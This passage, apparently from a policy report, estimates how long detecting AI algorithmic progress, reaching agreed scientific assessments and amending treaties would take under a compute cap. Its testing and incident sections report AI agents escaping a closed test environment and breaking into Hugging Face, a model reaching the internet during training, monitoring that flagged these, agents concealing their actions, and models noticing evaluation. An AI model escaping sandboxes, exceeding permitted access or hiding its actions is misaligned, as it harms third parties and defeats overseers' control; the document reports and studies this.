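Testing is slow partly because a model may not show everything it can do when asked. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, testers may have to fine-tune a model first, and must make sure that it isn't just refusing a dangerous task it could perform. Testing during training is harder because the model has not yet gone through the later stages that bring out its abilities. To save time, Anthropic let its testers start with a simple multiple-choice test and go further only if the model did well.

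OpenAI took 25 days to confirm a suspected danger in its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, as Reuters reported, the company said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that more evidence and further evaluations had led it to conclude that Astra did meet that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had full access to the model and had defined the threshold itself. It was also rewriting the framework during this period, as Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

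Outside testers have needed longer. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and published the result on 8 May, five to ten weeks later. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, OpenAI expected that outside evaluations might last weeks or months. Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days, but they review evidence the company has already collected.

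These durations suggest a range for the detection stage. If tests take place every three months and each takes five weeks, up to about four months pass between a change and a finding, which uses 0.27 orders of magnitude of the safety margin at 6x a year. If tests take place every six months and outside assessment takes four months, the delay is up to ten months and uses 0.65. The six months assumed in the earlier worked example falls between these estimates. Both estimates assume that the tests can detect the change.

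### When models outgrow the tests

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. For the early Mythos model, this was at least 16 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long, so the test could establish a lower limit but not an upper one, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A considerably more capable model might have scored about the same.

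A treaty body using such a test would record no further progress once models reached the test's ceiling, even though the danger level was still falling. The body could write longer tasks, but that is slow if skilled people have to complete each one to measure how long it takes.

Estimates of the pace of progress can also go out of date within months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and it then found newer models above both trends. The revision raised the estimated yearly increase from 2.8x to 5.9x in three months, which was also Anthropic's original testing interval. Both estimates measure task length across models trained with growing amounts of compute, so they are not rates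 of algorithmic progress.

Perplexity is a smoother measure. It shows how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen in training, so lower scores are better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers use it to compare their models. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code and reports the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI says it saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at scores below 0.8.

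Such a scale can show that models are improving after they have outgrown ordinary tests, but not which new abilities the improvement brings. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports him saying that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. The MIRI drafters had the same problem with scaling laws, which predict a closely related statistic.

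Very hard problems can fill part of the gap if testers set them repeatedly. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year when it upgraded to a model with a score of about 0.76. It then began to get answers to long-standing questions, one after another. The company noticed the change quickly because it already had the problems, and the mathematicians waiting for answers could recognise correct ones. A similar test for help with biological weapons would be much harder to run, since nobody can safely check whether the weapon works.

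### Abilities found after release

People keep finding better ways to use a model after its developer has tested it. In a hypothetical case in OpenAI's 2023 framework, staff discover a much more effective way of wording requests to the model, and now forecast that a model still in training will reach the Critical level for cybersecurity within six months. Under Anthropic's policy of the same year, if earlier tests had underestimated a released model's abilities, the company would stop supplying it to new customers, check how existing customers were using it and, in an emergency, add safeguards. Anthropic expected the sixfold buffer to make withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

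OpenAI's perplexity scores suggest how large such late gains can be. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If he is right, even the most careful tests of GPT-4 in 2023 could not have shown what developers would eventually get from a base model of that strength, because the methods did not yet exist.

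The evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI changed how its models split text into units after GPT-4, which may affect the comparison, and the company admits that the test set is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. GPT-5.2 is also a different model from GPT-4, with its own post-training, some of which may have needed a lot of compute that a cap would count.

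Testers should allow for as much further training as the cap permits. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as dangerous if later improvements costing less than 1 per cent as much as its original training could make it so. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, that is about 10^22 FLOP. The MIRI draft would let anyone use up to 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further, ten times as much. A test that followed Anthropic's old rule would therefore miss dangers that people could produce legally. Testers would have to fine-tune each model with the full 10^23 FLOP, in several different ways, and repeat the work when better methods appeared.

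### Incidents in 2026

Several incidents involving AI models in 2026 also indicate how long discovery takes. In the best documented one, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

| Incident | Happened | Discovered or traced | Disclosed | Time from event to last date |
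|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 7–9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government | 12 weeks |
| Anthropic's evaluation incidents | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| Google's incident | May | By September | Confirmed in September | 3–5 months |

Automatic monitoring can shorten the time to discovery. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach through a newer monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their closed test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In a separate incident in September, monitoring took less than 15 minutes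 to flag a model that had reached the internet during training, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September result is better evidence, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the replay. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute required, according to Constantin.

A rise in general capability would be much harder to notice than a break-in. A break-in happens at a particular time, leaves traces on the victim's computers and gives the victim a reason to complain. When the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, there is no single event to notice and no victim to report it. Monitoring systems detect behaviour the developer has forbidden, and a model that has become much better at biology breaks no rule by answering questions well.

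An incident can still reveal an ability that tests had missed. But incidents depend on the access and instructions the agents had, so a year with few incidents does not show that models have stopped improving. The models in these cases almost certainly took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so the incidents provide no evidence of what someone could achieve under a cap. However, the companies sometimes needed weeks or months to find out what their own models had done, which gives some reason to doubt that inspectors with less access would find out quickly.

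### Measuring what a fixed amount of compute can do

Developers test their best models, and each new one tends to use more compute than the last. Under a cap, testers would instead have to hold compute fixed and compare how capable a model someone could train with that amount this year and last year.

Article XIII of the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, provides for testing the models that developers train in the monitored band. The results could inform a later change to the cap.

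Testing models of several sizes would show directly how fast training methods are improving. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP in 2028 does as well as one trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2027, the compute needed for that level of ability has fallen tenfold in a year. Older models trained with more compute than the cap allows could also serve as reference points. If a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10^24, methods have become about three times as efficient since DeepSeek-V3.

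Perplexity might help inspectors notice danger, since it takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly. OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, partly because the company invested in more compute. Tracking scores at a fixed amount of compute would remove that influence. Scores from different companies are hard to compare because their models divide text into different units and learn from different data. Inspectors could correct for the units by measuring error per character, but not for the data. Perplexity also doesn't capture the effects of post-training, so inspectors would need to test practical ability too.

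A single comparison would be rough, because the result depends on the developer's skill, on whether the training data happened to suit the test, and on how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. Suppose each test measures the progress made so far with an error of σ = 0.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of two. If testers fit a straight line to n evenly spaced results over L years, the standard error of their estimate of g, the yearly progress in orders of magnitude, is

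(σ / L) √(12(n − 1) / (n(n + 1)))

Testing every three months for a year gives five results and a standard error of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. Progress of 6x a year and 12x a year differ by only 0.30, so a year of tests is not enough to distinguish them reliably. After two years there are nine results, the standard error is 0.15, and the difference is about twice the error. By then the faster rate would have used up 0.6 orders of magnitude more of the safety margin than the parties had planned for. Monthly tests would reduce the error after one year only to 0.27, and only if their errors were independent, which they would not be if testers used the same benchmarks every month.

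Anthropic has had similar difficulty defining when AI has begun to speed up AI research dramatically. Its July 2026 policy sets the threshold at progress that is twice the expected rate, and twice the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The company says this threshold has been difficult to apply.

Sudden advances should be easier to detect. A sevenfold reduction in the compute needed, like the transformer's, is nearly three times the assumed error, so one test might reveal it, provided someone had used the new method in a declared run.

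However, declared runs may not show the best that anyone could do. The draft would allow only approved techniques in the monitored band, but the danger level depends on every method that people know, including forbidden ones. Developers might also hide a strong result if they expected it to lead to a lower cap. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, which may also complicate the tests.

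The treaty's technical body could reduce these problems by training its own reference models every year, at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, with the best methods it could find. At 2025 prices, the largest would cost about a million dollars. These might be the most capable models anyone had trained since the cap took effect, so the body would have to guard them closely. It would also need permission to study the methods the treaty forbids others to develop.

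Even these tests would miss methods that people kept secret. The draft forbids keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. That many H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025 and can perform 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. A small group could therefore carry out an undeclared run well inside the monitored band with a legal number of chips. Inspectors might learn of it from an informer or intelligence work, but the model would not appear in the test series. If the group had found a method that saved a lot of compute, the series would still show slow progress.

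A cap also makes it hard to observe danger in time. As long as any margin remains, every legal model is below the danger level, so a dangerous result from a legal run means the margin is already gone. In the example with a three-year response and progress of 6x a year, testers would need warning signs that appear while the danger level is still 216 times the cap. Anthropic had been unable to justify even a sixfold buffer. The parties could instead lower the cap in line with the measured rate of progress, without waiting for signs of danger, but they would first have to agree on the rate.

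## How long it takes to reach an agreed scientific assessment

A lower cap is most restrictive for the states whose companies train the largest models, and those states will hesitate to act on a rival's measurements. Suppose American testers conclude that training methods are improving by 12x a year, while Chinese testers put the rate at 6x. After three years the two estimates imply caps that differ by a factor of eight. Such tests are rough, so each government would have grounds to dispute the other's figure. The assessment stage therefore lasts until enough parties accept a finding, which may be long after someone has made it.

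Most governments could not check such a finding themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts created by the UN General Assembly, says in its preliminary report that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to make a decision by the time there is enough evidence to justify it.

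### The International AI Safety Report

The first attempt at a shared assessment of advanced AI began in November 2023, when governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a scientific report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the report. His team published an interim version in May 2024, after about six months, and the first full report in January 2025, after almost fifteen months. The second full report followed in February 2026.

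Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, found a yearly report too slow because AI can change significantly within months, sometimes weeks. They decided to issue shorter Key Updates between editions, and published the first in October 2025 and the second in November.

The International AI Safety Report's writers can finish an edition in a year because no government has to approve it. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers consider the comments but keep full control of the text, and they make no policy recommendations (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

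Any government can therefore say that it never agreed to the conclusions. The countries listed as having nominated advisers for the 2026 edition include China but not the United States, and a cap of the kind MIRI proposes would need both countries.

### The UN panel

The General Assembly created its own panel on 26 August 2025 but did not appoint the members until February 2026. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that 117 states, including China and Russia, voted for the appointments, and that the United States and Paraguay voted against. The members' three-year term began on 12 February, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. They published their preliminary report less than five months later, on 1 July. It included test scores up to about May. Setting up the panel took longer than writing the report,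 so states that wait for signs of danger before choosing their experts could lose half a year.

The members worked quickly by keeping to what they could agree on. Maria Ressa, the journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, says in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) that they were deliberately cautious and included only findings with broad scientific consensus. No member had to endorse every point. They reached no confident conclusion on some questions that matter for a cap, including how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. Their mandate also excludes military uses of AI, which could be among the most important for the states that negotiate a cap.

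The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. A change that occurred just after the experts stopped collecting data for the first report might therefore not be covered until the second, about a year later.

The panel can also issue short briefs on urgent subjects. It published the first on 21 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's findings that the people running the test had overlooked basic security practices and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The panel saved time by releasing an unedited version, and it did not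 need the UN's approval.

Ten weeks is fast for 40 people from every region, but the subject made quick agreement easier. The break-in was a single event that both companies had already acknowledged, and the panel did not try to predict whether a severe loss of control would follow. At the launch, covered in The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree. The danger level belongs to the second group, because nobody can observe it while a cap works. A panel that waits for consensus would therefore probably take longest to agree on the danger level, which is the number the parties most need.

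The brief had some political effect. On the day it appeared, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres referring to a call for an institution that could convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. But Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" in a speech to the General Assembly the same month. The panel's two American members serve in a personal capacity, so their agreement does not commit their government.

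### Assessment cycles for ozone and climate

Parties to older treaties have more experience of turning science into joint findings. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out gases that destroy the ozone layer, requires its parties to assess their controls at least every four years. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels must report within a year of being convened. Between assessments, the parties can ask their technical experts for a report on a particular problem.

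The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes longer. Its sixth assessment cycle ran from October 2015 to March 2023. Scientists review thousands of studies and answer several rounds of comments, and then governments approve the summary of each report line by line. Even a special report on a narrower question, 1.5°C of warming, took almost three years, from governments' request in December 2015 to its release in October 2018. At meetings in 2024 and 2025, governments could not agree on when the main reports of the next cycle should appear.

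| Assessment | Who had to accept the text | Time from request or event to publication | Orders of magnitude used at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach | The panel's members | 10 weeks | 0.15 |
| UN panel's preliminary report, from the start of its term | The panel's members | 4½ months | 0.30 |
| International AI Safety Report, interim version | The writers | 6½ months | 0.42 |
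| International AI Safety Report, first full report | The writers | 15 months | 0.97 |
| IPCC special report on 1.5°C | Governments, for the summary | 2 years 10 months | 2.2 |
| IPCC sixth assessment | Governments, for the summaries | 7 years 5 months | 5.8 |

The table exaggerates the effect of government approval, because the IPCC also has far more literature to review. The approval meeting usually lasts a week or two, but authors know years in advance that every government will examine each sentence, and they schedule drafts and reviews accordingly.

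### The return of CFC-11

A breach of the Montreal Protocol shows how these stages work together when monitoring is good. The protocol banned production of CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, worldwide from 2010, with minor exemptions. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly as the amount left in the foam fell. Networks of stations had measured the concentration of CFC-11 in the air since the 1970s.

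In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, above the average for 2002 to 2012. They used models of the atmosphere to test whether changes in winds or faster release of the gas from demolished buildings could explain the slowdown, and concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again. A growing difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres suggested a northern source, and pollution reaching Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

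Locating the source took another year. In May 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from one station in South Korea and another in Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the rest, partly because few other industrial regions had stations close enough. By July 2018, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 in foam.

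The parties to the protocol discussed the problem in November 2018 and asked their technical experts for a report, receiving the final version in September 2019. Meanwhile, China inspected foam makers and acted against illegal producers. In February 2021, Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had fallen by 26 per cent between 2018 and 2019, to about their 2008 to 2012 level. In a companion paper, Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported a matching fall in eastern China. They inferred that production had begun to drop in 2017 or 2018, so some of the improvement may have started before anyone published the original finding.

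Detection was the slowest part. More than five years passed between the first rise in emissions and the 2018 paper, and a compute cap would lose about 4.2 orders of magnitude of its margin in that time at 6x a year. The technical experts' final report came sixteen months after the paper, which would take another 1.0 order of magnitude. Both delays were tolerable under the treaty because ozone depletion builds up gradually. Even so, Montzka and colleagues estimated that the illegal production had left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 in foam and other products, which will leak for decades. Models trained under an outdated cap would also remain after states had corrected the cap.

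The scientists had advantages that AI assessors lack. They could measure the gas directly in the atmosphere, where nobody could hide emissions, and they used units that nobody disputed. They also knew what level of emissions to expect if everyone obeyed the treaty. Because they were looking for a violation of an existing ban, China could act on their findings under rules it had already accepted. If better algorithms make a compute cap less effective, the parties have to accept a new restriction even though nobody has broken the old one.

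### Whether states would accept an independent body's findings

A permanent technical body with its own staff, test models and access to developers could save most of the time that temporary panels spend on appointments, planning and consultation. If it could also publish findings without the parties' consent, no state could delay an assessment by disputing the wording. The CFC-11 case supports this arrangement, because the researchers published when they were confident, without asking the parties, and China acted on evidence from stations in other countries.

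Line-by-line approval by governments is slow and gives an assessment only weak protection against being dismissed later. The argument for it is that a government will more easily dismiss a finding it had no part in making, and can hardly claim not to recognise conclusions it has approved. But in December 2018, two months after governments had approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a proposal for the UN climate conference to "welcome" the report. They had taken part in the approval and still would not endorse the result once it might affect what they had to do.

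A legal right to raise the alarm is also of little use to a scientific body until it has data and working methods. The European Union's scientific panel can alert the AI Office, which regulates general-purpose AI, to systemic risks. The European Commission appointed the panel's experts in June 2026, and its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that they contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. On 23 November the experts were still discussing the scope of their first work on evaluations and on biological and other risks.

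A common record would help assessors agree sooner, because they could begin with facts already collected. In October 2026, about 400 scientists proposed an international body that would keep a register of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Assessors would learn little from the register about declining compute requirements, though.

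Faster assessment also risks false alarms. If the body lowered its estimate of the danger level after one unusual test and later had to withdraw the finding, companies would have stopped lawful work for nothing, and states would be slower to believe the next warning. Testers need about two years to tell progress of 6x a year from 12x, so no change in procedure can produce a reliable finding about the rate of progress within weeks. The parties could, however, agree to act on weaker evidence.

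States could save more time by agreeing on the assessment method before they adopt the cap. They would decide which models to train, which tests to use and how large a change counts as a finding. The technical body would then apply those rules. States would argue about the method before they knew whom the results would hurt. A state that disliked a later result could still claim that the tests had become unreliable, and it would sometimes be right, because tests can become too easy for newer models. But it would have to show what had gone wrong with a procedure it had accepted.

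### How long to allow

Ten weeks is a defensible lower limit for the assessment stage, and it uses 0.15 orders of magnitude of the margin at 6x a year. This limit assumes that the assessment body already exists and has full access to the evidence, that the change is large and obvious, such as a sevenfold saving in compute, and that the parties have promised in advance to accept the body's finding. The last assumption is untested for AI, since none of the assessments so far obliged a state to give up anything.

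If independent experts write the assessment and governments only comment, six to fifteen months is more realistic, which corresponds to a safety margin of 0.4 to 1.0 orders of magnitude. The earlier worked example's nine months is within this range. Meeting this timeline would require the experts to have their evidence when they start and the key states to accept a text they had not approved.

About three years, or 2.3 orders of magnitude, is a reasonable upper limit for planning. It assumes that governments insist on approving the conclusions, as they did for the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, or that the evidence is ambiguous enough to need two more years of tests. A full assessment cycle like the IPCC's last one, which took seven and a half years, would be far too slow. To keep its original margin over that time, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall below 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which one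 H100 can perform in about half an hour.

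## How long treaties have taken to change

Once the parties accept that the danger level has fallen, they still have to adopt a lower cap and make it binding. The earlier worked example allowed eighteen months for this, six to decide and twelve for entry into force. Some treaties have changed faster, but one amendment from 1999 has still not entered into force.

How long a treaty takes to change depends largely on the procedure. An amendment to a treaty's text normally binds only the states that ratify it, meaning that they formally accept it after any approval their own law requires. Many treaties also have a simplified procedure for changing numbers, lists and technical annexes, and these changes can bind states without ratification. The table covers both procedures and three agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Its last column shows the margin a compute cap would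 lose between adoption and entry into force, assuming progress of 6x a year.

| Change | Procedure | Proposed | Adopted or signed | In force | Delay after adoption | Orders of magnitude used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA statute, larger board | Amendment | By 1999 | 1 October 1999 | Not by April 2026 | Over 26 years | Over 20 |
| Nuclear material convention | Amendment | 5 July 2004 | 8 July 2005 | 8 May 2016 | 10 years 10 months | 8.4 |
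| Kyoto Protocol, Doha Amendment | Amendment | Talks from 2005 | 8 December 2012 | 31 December 2020 | 8 years | 6.3 |
| Montreal Protocol, Kigali Amendment | Amendment | 2009 | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | 2 years 2 months | 1.7 |
| Montreal Protocol, faster HCFC phase-out | Adjustment | 14 March 2007 | 21 September 2007 | 14 May 2008 | 8 months | 0.5 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, new nerve agents | Technical change | October 2018 | 27 November 2019 | 7 June 2020 | 6 months | 0.4 |
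| Ship and port security rules | Tacit acceptance | November 2001 | 12 December 2002 | 1 July 2004 | 19 months | 1.2 |
| International Health Regulations | Tacit acceptance | By September 2022 | 1 June 2024 | 19 September 2025 | 16 months | 1.0 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Two-party treaty | 1974 | 3 July 1974 | 11 December 1990 | 16 years 5 months | 12.8 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, protocol | Two-party amendment | 1974 | 3 July 1974 | 24 May 1976 | 23 months | 1.5 |
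| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Two-party treaty | Talks from 1981 | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 6 months | 0.4 |

### Amendments that need ratification

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally obliged states to guard nuclear material mainly while it was in international transport. Its amendment extended this duty to material and facilities inside each country. According to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005), several states first called the convention incomplete in 1999. An expert meeting concluded in May 2001 that it needed strengthening. A drafting group then met six times between December 2001 and March 2003 without agreeing on every provision.

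The formal procedure began only in July 2004, when the agency's Director General circulated a proposed amendment from Austria and 24 other states. It took more than six months for a majority of the parties, 55 in all, to ask for a conference. The conference lasted five days and adopted the amendment by consensus.

Each state then had to ratify the amendment, which would enter into force thirty days after two-thirds of the parties had done so. The IAEA's *Key Nuclear Security Agreement to Enter Into Force on 8 May* reports that Nicaragua's ratification, the 102nd, met this condition. By then, almost eleven years had passed since the conference.

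Domestic law accounts for some of the delay. According to *Senate Executive Report 110-24*, which a US Senate committee issued in September 2008, every party had to make additional acts punishable under its own criminal law. The United States did not ratify until July 2015, after Congress had created the new offences. Lowering a compute cap might avoid this step if each party's legislation already banned training above whatever limit the treaty currently set.

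The convention's growing membership also raised the target, which can slow any amendment that must be ratified by a fixed share of a treaty's parties. If 55 states were a majority in January 2005, there were at most 109 parties, and two-thirds of them would have been at most 73. World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016) reports 152 parties by the time the amendment took effect, so it needed 102 ratifications.

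The Doha Amendment set emission targets for the Kyoto Protocol's second period, from 2013 to 2020. It needed acceptances from three-quarters of the parties, or 144 states, according to the UNFCCC, the secretariat for the UN climate treaties. IISD's *Doha Amendment Reaches 80 Ratifications* (2017) counted 80 acceptances more than four and a half years after its adoption. Nigeria supplied the 144th on 2 October 2020, hours before the deadline, according to Climate Home News's *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020). After the protocol's required ninety-day wait, the amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period its targets covered, according to the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020).

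The European Union had passed laws to meet its own target years earlier. States can comply with a limit before it legally binds them. The response time for a compute cap ends when developers obey the lower cap, so eight years overstates the delay a process like Doha's would have caused. But rivals know that a government complying voluntarily can stop whenever one of them pulls ahead.

The amendment that has not yet taken effect would enlarge the IAEA's board of governors. Two-thirds of the agency's members, or 120 states, must accept it. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) lists 68 acceptances by June 2025, and the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*, adds Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026. Of those 70 states, 41 accepted by the end of 2004 and 29 in the two decades since. At the later rate,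 the remaining 50 acceptances would take about another 37 years. The United States, China and Russia are not among the 70.

Some of these states may object to a larger board because it would change who has influence over the agency. That does not explain the slow progress of a second amendment, which the same conference approved on the same day and which would let the agency budget for two years at a time. The IAEA's *Amendement de l'article XIV.A du Statut* (2025) was still reporting on its progress in July 2025. Few governments can feel strongly about two-year budgets, so most have probably never found a reason to spend parliamentary time on the amendment.

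Negotiators can speed up a treaty's entry into force by requiring fewer ratifications. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol limits hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration that warm the climate. It needed only 20 ratifications and had them by November 2017, thirteen months after adoption. It entered into force on 1 January 2019, the earliest date its text allowed. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Ozone Timeline*, the parties had discussed the gases for six years before agreeing to work towards an amendment.

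A treaty that enters into force with 20 ratifications still leaves most states unbound. China accepted Kigali in June 2021 and the United States in October 2022. For a compute cap, those dates would matter most, and the six years between adoption and the American ratification would use up 4.7 orders of magnitude of the margin. UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) reports that the amendment had 169 parties in November 2025, nine years after its adoption. States that ratify late are also not bound immediately. Pakistan ratified on 22 October 2025 and was bound from 20 January 2026, according to *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

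### The Montreal Protocol's fast track

The Kigali Amendment had to be ratified because the Montreal Protocol had never covered HFCs. For substances the protocol already controls, the parties can use a quicker procedure called adjustment. It lets them change how much of a substance states may produce or consume, and by when, as well as the figures for how strongly each substance damages the ozone layer or warms the climate. UNEP's *Article 2*, which sets out the procedure, requires an amendment to add new substances.

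An adjustment starts from the protocol's regular expert assessments. The secretariat must send any proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment with two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's official records, then notifies every party, and six months later the adjustment binds all of them. A state that voted against it cannot opt out without leaving the protocol.

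According to UNEP, the original voting rule also required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the controlled substances, so the heaviest users could block a change together. The London Amendment, as published by UNEP, replaced this weighting with the two separate majorities. In practice, the parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how a large state would react to being outvoted.

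At several meetings the parties adopted an adjustment and an amendment together, so the times they took to enter into force can be compared fairly directly. In London on 29 June 1990 they tightened the existing limits by adjustment and added new substances by amendment. The adjustments entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, and the amendment seventeen months later, on 10 August 1992. After the Copenhagen meeting of November 1992, the gap was nine months. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* gives 22 September 1993 for the adjustments, and ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* gives 14 June 1994 for the amendment. Growth of 6x a year amounts to 1.1 orders of magnitude over seventeen months.

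The larger difference was in who was bound. Each set of adjustments applied to every party within a year, but the last parties did not ratify the four amendments before Kigali until 2014, according to UNEP's timeline. An amendment that enters into force for 20 states and reaches the rest over two decades would be useless for a compute cap, because developers could train in the states that had not ratified it.

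Most of the time taken by the 2007 adjustment, which used the fast track, went to the notice period and the wait for the change to become binding. The adjustment brought forward the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry had adopted as replacements for more damaging gases. The United States submitted its proposal on 14 March, just over six months before the September meeting and barely within the notice deadline, according to the EPA's *Montreal Protocol Amendments*. *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer* reports that the delegates reconciled six proposals in five days. The result became binding on 14 May 2008 (IISD 2008).

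The whole process took fourteen months, which is 0.9 orders of magnitude of growth at 6x a year. The notice period took just over six months, and the fixed wait at the end took six. Most of the remaining time, nearly eight weeks, passed between the meeting and the official notification. The length of this step varies. The United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* shows that the changes of 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996, which implies that notification took about two months, after subtracting the six-month wait. After the Copenhagen meeting, it took about four.

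The 14-month figure is for a well-timed proposal. The parties normally meet once a year, so a proposal that missed the notice deadline by a day would wait 18 months for the following year's meeting and take about 26 months in total to become binding. The parties could shorten the final six-month wait by setting a different period in their decision, but they cannot shorten the notice period this way.

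The change also entered into force well before the new limits applied. Developing countries did not have to freeze their HCFC production and consumption until 2013, just over five years after the decision. This gave companies time to retool, which must have made agreement easier. The parties to a compute cap could not give developers five years, because progress of 6x a year would use up 3.9 orders of magnitude of the safety margin in that time.

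### Adding nerve agents to the chemical weapons list

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a fast track for technical changes to its schedules, the lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent, which the schedules did not name. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of these chemicals that October.

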